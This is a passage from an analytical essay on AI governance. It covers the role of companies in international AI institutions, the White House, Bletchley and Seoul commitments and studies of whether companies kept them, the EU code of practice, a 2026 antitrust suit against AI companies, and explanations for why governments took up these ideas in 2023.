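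In AI, the main precursor was the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Charities and researchers also joined, but it was not an agreement with governments. Bremmer and Suleyman praised it in *The AI power paradox* as the kind of mixed forum the world needed. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes.

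The 2023 proposals asked companies to accept specific duties for their most advanced models, such as testing them for dangerous abilities. This was newer than the idea of states and companies signing the same document, which already had precedents in technology governance. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had also wanted companies involved from the beginning in their earlier design for an international AI body.

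### Where the 2023 designs placed companies

Bremmer and Suleyman made the strongest case for direct participation. They argued that companies "should be parties to international summits and signatories to any agreements on AI", because a handful of private firms controlled what AI could do and who could use it. Companies would not have the same rights as states, and states would keep a final veto over policy. Suleyman was then running Inflection AI, one of the firms that would have gained a seat, and their article mentions this.

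The 2023 proposals described the industry accurately. Stanford University's AI Index counted 32 significant machine-learning models from industry in 2022 and three from academia. A government that wanted to know how developers built such models, or to examine one before release, had to ask a company. Chatham House (2024) describes a similar dependence in war. Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion relied on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, and it was unclear who had the final say over its use.

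But needing a company's cooperation is not a reason to let it vote on its own rules. States also depend on banks for financial information, and they can demand it by law. The argument supports using companies as advisers and getting access to their models. It supports making them members only if they will not cooperate otherwise, or if governments have no practical way to compel them.

Ho and colleagues treated companies differently in each of the four institutions they proposed. The Commission on Frontier AI would be intergovernmental, so companies could not be members. The Governance Organization could be intergovernmental or "multi-stakeholder", meaning open to companies and civil society as well, and it might monitor compliance with industry groups' help. The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a public-private partnership that could buy access to developers' technology. The AI Safety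 Project would get models through agreements with leading developers, who might also help start it.

Rumman Chowdhury, one of Ho's co-authors, had proposed a more demanding arrangement in *Wired* that spring. As *International AI Institutions* describes it, every company that makes or uses generative AI would help fund a global body. The companies could advise this body, but it would make "independent binding decisions" and could order changes to a model or halt its use. Their money would come without conditions, to keep them from buying influence.

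Chowdhury does not explain in the quoted parts of the plan where the power to bind companies would come from. Companies could grant it by contract, as Meta has done on a small scale with its Oversight Board. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the board and agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts, though not its wider recommendations. A company is unlikely to give up control of its main product by contract, so a body that could halt the use of a model would probably need states to pass laws.

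Trager and colleagues instead proposed an organisation that would certify states and "not firms or AI projects", leaving national regulators to oversee companies. This avoids the legal problem of making a company party to a treaty. Companies can still influence the standards by lobbying the governments that write them, but voters can at least remove a government that concedes too much.

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

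On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of an archive of AI policy documents, lists eight duties:

- test systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers;
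- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content;
- publish what systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
- study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

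The companies made these promises to one government, although the Biden administration had consulted 20 others, including Japan, Britain, Kenya and Chile. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The commitments at first covered only models more powerful than the best then available from any company. A firm that was behind its competitors could therefore release a new model without any of these duties applying to it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

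Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. It gave companies a way to share safety information, which the White House commitments had called for. It also supports safety research and collects good practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum's members are companies, so a government can receive information from it but has no vote on what it does.

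### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley summit produced a separate statement on testing, which the UK government released as *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten states and the EU took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. So did Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part, though it had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the day before.

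Everyone present acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test their models and that governments have a growing role in making sure outsiders test them too, before and after release. Governments planned to build their own testing capacity and share results where it was safe. The UK government presented this as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge the safety of their models.

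The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model or set a deadline for doing so. The lack of access that *Politico* reported in April 2024 involved three of the four major developers that had separately agreed to testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made more detailed promises to the British and South Korean governments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined later, including the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax but not DeepSeek.

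AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

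This goes further than anything in the White House commitments, because a company promised governments that it would abandon a product under some conditions. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. The thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements" that the company's home government has joined. A future treaty could therefore affect these frameworks without any company signing it, but the clause has little effect until states agree on limits.

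| | White House, July 2023 | Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 10 | 16, later 20 |
| Governments | United States | 10 states and the EU | Britain and South Korea |
| Most concrete duty of companies | Test models before release, partly with outside experts | None with a deadline | Publish a safety framework with thresholds by February 2025 |
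| Official checks on compliance | None | None | None |

### Which promises companies kept

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed study of the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%.

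Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, one of the most important promises for preventing misuse. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores probably understate the companies' security, because companies had not promised to publish how they guard their weights and may have good reasons not to. The promise also made little sense for some signatories that mostly did not develop their own models.

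The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, but they are also among the largest developers, with more staff to test models and write reports, so the scores do not show that the forum improves its members' behaviour. Two of the 30 questions concern a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information, so joining may itself have raised their scores. The study also does not establish what companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for example, had already hired outside testers for GPT-4.

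The record on Seoul is clearer because companies had to produce a document by a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the promise on time. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither had written the document the commitments required.

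Twelve companies published frameworks, more than half of them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A few leading developers had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The deadline probably encouraged others to follow, which is an achievement for an agreement without penalties.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Outside reviewers with access to internal records could help, and Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*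 (2025).

### Capture, exit and legitimacy

Critics of direct participation worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulator so much that the rules serve the industry. Bremmer and Suleyman warned of this themselves. A company that takes part in negotiations knows far more about its models than most officials do, and it can favour rules that it already follows but smaller competitors would find expensive.

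Companies have since begun to design the institutions as well. In June and July 2026 the chief executives of the three leading American AI companies published plans for governing AI. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* criticises the resulting regime as having "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory outside testing, with fines based on revenue and legal power to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can expel a firm because the law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency supervises it. Without similar laws, an AI company could leave the proposed body.

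A general weakness of voluntary commitments is that they are easy to leave. A state can usually leave a treaty too, but it often has to give notice and normally remains bound until the notice period ends. The Seoul signatories may change their approach at any time if they publish their reasons. Less than a year after Seoul, OpenAI rewrote its rule on which models it could release.

Companies are also less permanent than states, and a company's promise means little if the people who could keep it have moved to another firm. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection AI's staff. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months later, and METR lists it among the companies without a safety framework.

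The objection about legitimacy would remain even if every company kept its promises. A government can claim to act for its citizens, while a company's managers answer mainly to its owners. Eight of the ten companies in the Bletchley testing statement were American, and Google DeepMind belonged to an American parent. No African or Latin American government took part. Giving companies votes in an international body would add to the influence of the countries that already have the most. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, suggests that companies should be part of the conversation "but not owners of it".

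Leaving companies out has drawbacks too. Chesterman points out that in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, states committed themselves to various actions by 2030 but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Since the companies had promised nothing, nobody could later accuse them of breaking a promise. When companies do sign a promise, critics can at least measure their conduct against it, as studies of the White House and Seoul commitments did.

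### A voluntary code backed by law

The EU has combined binding law with a voluntary code that companies can sign. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. If developers of the most powerful models sign its safety chapter, they must write a safety framework, much as they promised to do at Seoul, and send it to the EU's AI Office.

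Roughly two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

Although Meta refused to sign the code, it must still show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and it may face more questions from the AI Office. Signatories can show compliance more simply by following the code. But a company that declined to sign at Seoul took on no duty. California has also turned part of the Seoul promise into law by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

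These laws make companies subject to national or EU law, even when they have also signed an agreement. Companies can help write the details of a duty but cannot cancel it. This is closer to Trager and colleagues' proposal than to Bremmer and Suleyman's, although no international organisation certifies the governments involved.

### The antitrust suit of September 2026

Agreements among companies can also break the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and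 Hassabis publicly agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down together, but not to a company doing so on its own.

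American courts usually require plaintiffs to show evidence of an actual agreement, and competitors who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made one. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. But if the companies did make a deal, good intentions might not be a valid defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The judges held that the association could not replace competition with its own view of what was safe.

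The suit affects one of the earliest ideas among the 2023 proposals. In May of that year, OpenAI's founders suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Under the Seoul commitments, each company instead sets its own thresholds and decides separately whether to stop, which makes the commitments weak as safety rules but much harder to challenge in court under antitrust law than a shared limit would be.

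In the September essay, Amodei recognised the problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between companies "or at least" enabled them. Permission to talk would reduce the legal risk, but the companies would still decide how much to slow down. If governments agreed on a limit and wrote it into their own laws, each company could obey it without making a deal with its competitors, and voters would have some say over the limit.

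## Why these ideas appeared together in 2023

Between May and November 2023, pre-release testing, compute thresholds, state testing institutes and company commitments all moved from research papers and blog posts into government announcements. The timing has three main possible explanations. New evidence from language models may have made new ideas necessary. A small group of researchers may already have had the ideas and found an audience once ChatGPT was front-page news. Or companies and governments may have promoted the ideas because they would benefit from them.

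People often use these explanations both for why somebody thought of an idea and for why people with power took it up, which can happen years later. If a company asked for licences in 2023, for example, that may help explain why governments discussed licences, but it does not show that the company came up with the idea.

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of policy change, which *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) summarises as the meeting of three streams: problems, proposals and politics. Specialists keep proposals in circulation until a problem and a favourable political mood open a "policy window", which may soon close. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes an earlier case between 1944 and 1951, when leading politicians seriously considered handing dangerous atomic technology to an international organisation,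 an idea that would normally have seemed naive. The plan failed as the Cold War began. If 2023 was a window of this kind, most of the proposals should be older than the public excitement.

### What the two main papers cite

If findings from language models prompted the ideas, the 2023 papers should cite those findings as reasons for their proposals. The two most relevant are the July paper by Ho and colleagues, which proposes designs for international institutions, and the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which proposes domestic regulation.

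| | Ho and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 11 | 24 |
| Authors who had published on AI governance before 2022 | At least 4 | At least 9 |
| Authors with ties to an AI company | 5 | 9 |
| References | 50 | About 285 |
| References about language models, judging by title | 4 or 5 | Roughly 70–90 |

The paper by Anderljung and colleagues fits the prediction well. They cite work on language models, mostly from 2022 and 2023, to support their account of why frontier models are hard to regulate. These references cover sudden gains in ability, the use of tools, ways around safeguards, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. They draw many of their remedies from older regulation in other industries, citing rules for airports, power stations, banks, new medicines and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

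The progress of language models does not explain Ho and colleagues' paper well, because they respond to a political demand more than to any particular experiment. Their first two examples of dangerous scientific abilities are the toxic-molecule experiment and AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and neither involves a language model. For their statement that experts and policymakers had "recently begun to call for" global initiatives, they cite seven sources, all from 2023, including a speech by the UN Secretary-General.

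Citations are only a rough guide to what caused an idea. Authors often look for references after they have decided what to argue, and Ho and colleagues had little need to tell readers in July 2023 that chatbots had improved. But the dates also suggest that ChatGPT's release did not give researchers these ideas. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, and some outsiders had been using GPT-3 since 2020, so people who studied language models professionally learned much less from the launch than the general public did.

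### Who had been working on this already

As the continuity explanation predicts, many of the names and ideas in the 2023 proposals had appeared in earlier work. In April 2020, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-3, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended outside audits, red teaming and more precise measurement of the compute that AI projects use. Seven of its authors also co-wrote the 2023 paper on frontier regulation: Anderljung, Avin, Brundage, Gillian Hadfield, Sara Hooker, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe. Two of that paper's other authors had written on the subject by 2021. Jess Whittlestone had proposed that governments measure AI, and Eric Horvitz had served on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

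Four of Ho's co-authors (Yoshua Bengio, Brundage, Allan Dafoe and Hadfield) had also worked on the 2020 paper. Others, such as Duncan Snidal and Margaret Levi, were political scientists known for studying how institutions get people or states to cooperate. They could help work out what kind of international body might put the AI researchers' ideas into practice, a question those researchers had mostly left open.

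The September 2022 seminar that discussed early work for the Ho paper took place before ChatGPT's release. The paper's reference list also includes two manuscripts with no date or publisher, one on computing power and one on international governance. Both were written largely by people from the same circle. It is therefore unlikely that anyone invented the whole set of ideas in the spring of 2023, though the seminar does not show which parts of the final paper existed by the time it was held.

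The 2023 proposals drew much more on research on AI safety and policy than on earlier designs for international agencies. Ho and colleagues cite none of the seven older designs compared earlier, from Wilson's treaty to Chesterman's agency. Their clearest link to that tradition is a 2018 article calling for an intergovernmental panel on AI. The earlier designers, many of them lawyers, had said little about testing models. In 2023, researchers who had spent years working on audits and computing power began designing institutions too. This may best explain why several technical ideas entered the international proposals at once.

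Social scientists call such a group an epistemic community, a network of experts whose knowledge gives them a claim to advise on policy. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They trace many of the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), their study identifies close personal networks and shared jargon as sources of influence, but also identifies a risk that everyone will come to think alike.

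Donations helped build the community before governments were interested. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that funding for governance research ran ahead of publications, and that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the FTX Future Fund, which spent heavily on related causes in 2022. The fund closed that November, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, when the cryptocurrency company behind it went bankrupt. Donations can therefore explain why so many researchers had proposals ready, but they are a poor explanation for the sudden demand, which came just after the community had lost one of its largest new donors.

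### How the audience changed

Before ChatGPT, officials often doubted that catastrophic risks deserved their time. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed people involved in governing emerging technologies, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. Scepticism was one of the four main themes. The study shows how unreceptive officials could be, although it covered catastrophic risks in general and did not measure opinion on AI.

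*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists conditions under which experts tend to influence policy. The issue should be uncertain and prominent, and the experts need access to decision-makers. It also helps if they agree among themselves, get involved early and work in a field with respected data and technical systems. Before 2022, AI researchers met several of these conditions but mostly lacked a prominent issue. They could offer officials numbers such as training compute, and few laws stood in the way of new ideas.

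*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) has the best measurement of how news coverage of AI changed. It covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it. Software labelled the kind of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning, a statement or a person in a position of leadership.

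Warnings tripled as a share of these labels, and statements and leaders also became more common. The researchers take this to mean that experts and people in power had a larger part in the coverage. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people also read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. The share of sentences in which they judged that it was rose from 35% to 64% for one reader and from 31% to 67.5% for the other.

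Much of this concern was about ordinary misuse, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague references to AI as a threat also roughly doubled. A politician reading these sites in May 2023 would have seen general alarm much more often than detailed arguments about bioweapons or compute. A proposal about dangerous models could benefit from that alarm even if it addressed a different danger.

The study is limited because it leaves out paywalled newspapers, which officials may read more than the public does, and because Google's search results may favour recent articles. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. But the alarm was already widespread in their data, which end on 31 May 2023, so neither of the July papers can have created it.

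Academics may have led this debate more than politicians did. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion articles published in leading Swedish newspapers since the early 2010s. Its preliminary results suggest that academics were steering the discussion while party politicians said relatively little. Sweden is only one country and has no leading AI company, but the finding fits Kingdon's account, in which specialists have proposals while politicians are still deciding what they think.

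Some of those specialists soon gained influence with the government. TIME reported in 2023 that Whittlestone spent much of her time advising British officials ahead of the summit. Two of the seven recent calls for action that Ho and colleagues cite also came from people who moved into government. Ian Hogarth warned about "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April and was chairing Britain's taskforce by June. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only frontier researcher Hogarth found in the department, had co-written a report for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank.

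Access did not guarantee success everywhere. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published plans for AI policy. The plans drew attention mainly for their emphasis on innovation, but they also had a section on risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw the AI safety community's influence in that section but doubted how far that influence went.

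### What companies stood to gain

If the interest explanation is right, the ideas should favour the people who promoted them. Nine of the frontier paper's 24 authors and five of the institutions paper's 11 had ties to AI companies, so the industry was certainly involved. But most of the authors worked elsewhere, and the frontier paper states that their employers did not necessarily endorse it.

Company ties are also ambiguous. OpenAI's employees had GPT-4 for months before its release, so they may have started worrying about it sooner than other people. An author's job at OpenAI could therefore support either the evidence explanation or the interest explanation.

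*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's classic argument for suspicion, that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. It adds that AI is especially vulnerable to this because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms control most of the resources. Anderljung and colleagues cite Stigler's 1971 article themselves.

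Their proposal fits his theory only in part. Licences could hold back new companies, and rules on releasing model weights would burden firms that give their models away. But a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt small competitors, and an industry trying to keep them out would be unlikely to propose that. The companies had a clearer interest in protecting the products they were already selling, which the threshold did not cover.

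OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this interest. In 2022 it lobbied for changes to the EU's AI Act, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. Together, these positions favor light rules for current systems and strong rules for future ones. A sincere fear of future systems would explain these positions equally well, as it would OpenAI's post that month.

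Later disputes are a better test, because a company risks more by supporting a law than by supporting an idea. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes how companies and campaigners first agreed that the riskiest uses needed "guardrails", but disagreed about which risks and which safeguards. It attributes the 2024 veto of California's SB 1047 to intense company lobbying. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor himself said he vetoed it because a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

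Chesterman describes companies as accepting regulation in theory while opposing "any specific proposals in practice". This is a little too strong, since Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law. Companies' opposition to binding versions of these ideas is evidence against the claim that they designed the ideas to keep out competitors, but it is consistent with the claim that they welcomed the ideas while the commitments were vague and voluntary.

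Experts who study industry influence worry mostly about this weaker kind of regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Kevin Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 of them. Their main fears were that industry would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence what officials discuss. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined news coverage of major AI events for such behaviour and, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, identified 27 patterns, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Both studies help to show how influence works, but they cannot show what governments would have done in 2023 without it.

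Critics also accuse executives of using talk of extinction to dominate the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes two claims in this accusation: that executives are prominent, and that talk of existential risk made them so. Executives are prominent, but many scientists signed the same warnings, and the head of a company with a hundred million users would have received attention anyway.

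OpenAI's vocabulary suggests that the company built on an existing interest in safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traced the word "safety" through the company's web articles and publications. The word was rare before 2019, and from 2020 to 2022 it appeared in phrases about evaluation and compliance. Mentions rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, increasingly in connection with risk and governance. OpenAI was therefore writing about safety before politicians took an interest in it, and wrote far more about it afterwards, although some of the increase may reflect a growing company that published more.

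### What governments stood to gain

Governments also had their own interests. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic two weeks before announcing the AI Safety Summit. The Global Partnership on AI already existed, but using it would not have put Britain in charge. In *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful*, McBride criticised the government for ignoring the partnership and for letting a small group of organisations and individuals influence the summit's direction.

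Officials also acted before some of the most relevant evidence was available. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* mentions that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, were still studying whether language models helped people plan biological attacks more than the internet did. RAND reported no significant difference in January 2024, after the Bletchley summit had ended and Biden's order had set a special threshold for biological models. Acting early can be sensible when the possible harm is great, but governments cannot have been responding to proof that the harm had become more likely.

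Political enthusiasm then faded while the models kept improving. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with the first high-level international process on advanced AI and describes its later sharp change of course. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought the event was more like a trade show than a forum for managing AI. If political support had depended mainly on scientific evidence, it should have grown over those two years. Kingdon's theory explains the reversal more easily, since the political mood had changed and the policy window had closed.

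Evidence helped bring the American government back in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at hacking. Officials already feared cyberattacks and had agencies responsible for stopping them. Governments seem to act fastest on evidence of a danger they already understand.

### Different answers to the two questions

Continuity with earlier work best explains why people thought of these ideas. The names, the earlier papers and the seminar of September 2022 all suggest that a research community had been working on parts of the package for years. Evidence from language models is nearly as strong an explanation, because it gave that community reasons to concentrate on general-purpose models and on abilities nobody had predicted. The two explanations overlap, since many of the same people had been studying language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Commercial interest is the weakest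 explanation, because several ideas had precursors from lawyers and academics with nothing to sell. However, company employees were part of the community from early on, so nobody can completely separate commercial interest from continuity.

Politics and public attention best explain why governments took up the ideas. Any minister could type a question into ChatGPT and be impressed by the answer. This made AI an urgent subject but gave them little guidance on which policy to choose. The researchers had proposals ready, the leading companies were willing to be associated with them, and Britain wanted to host a summit. Company interests help to explain why nearly all of the first agreements were voluntary and why the strictest duties applied to models that did not exist yet.
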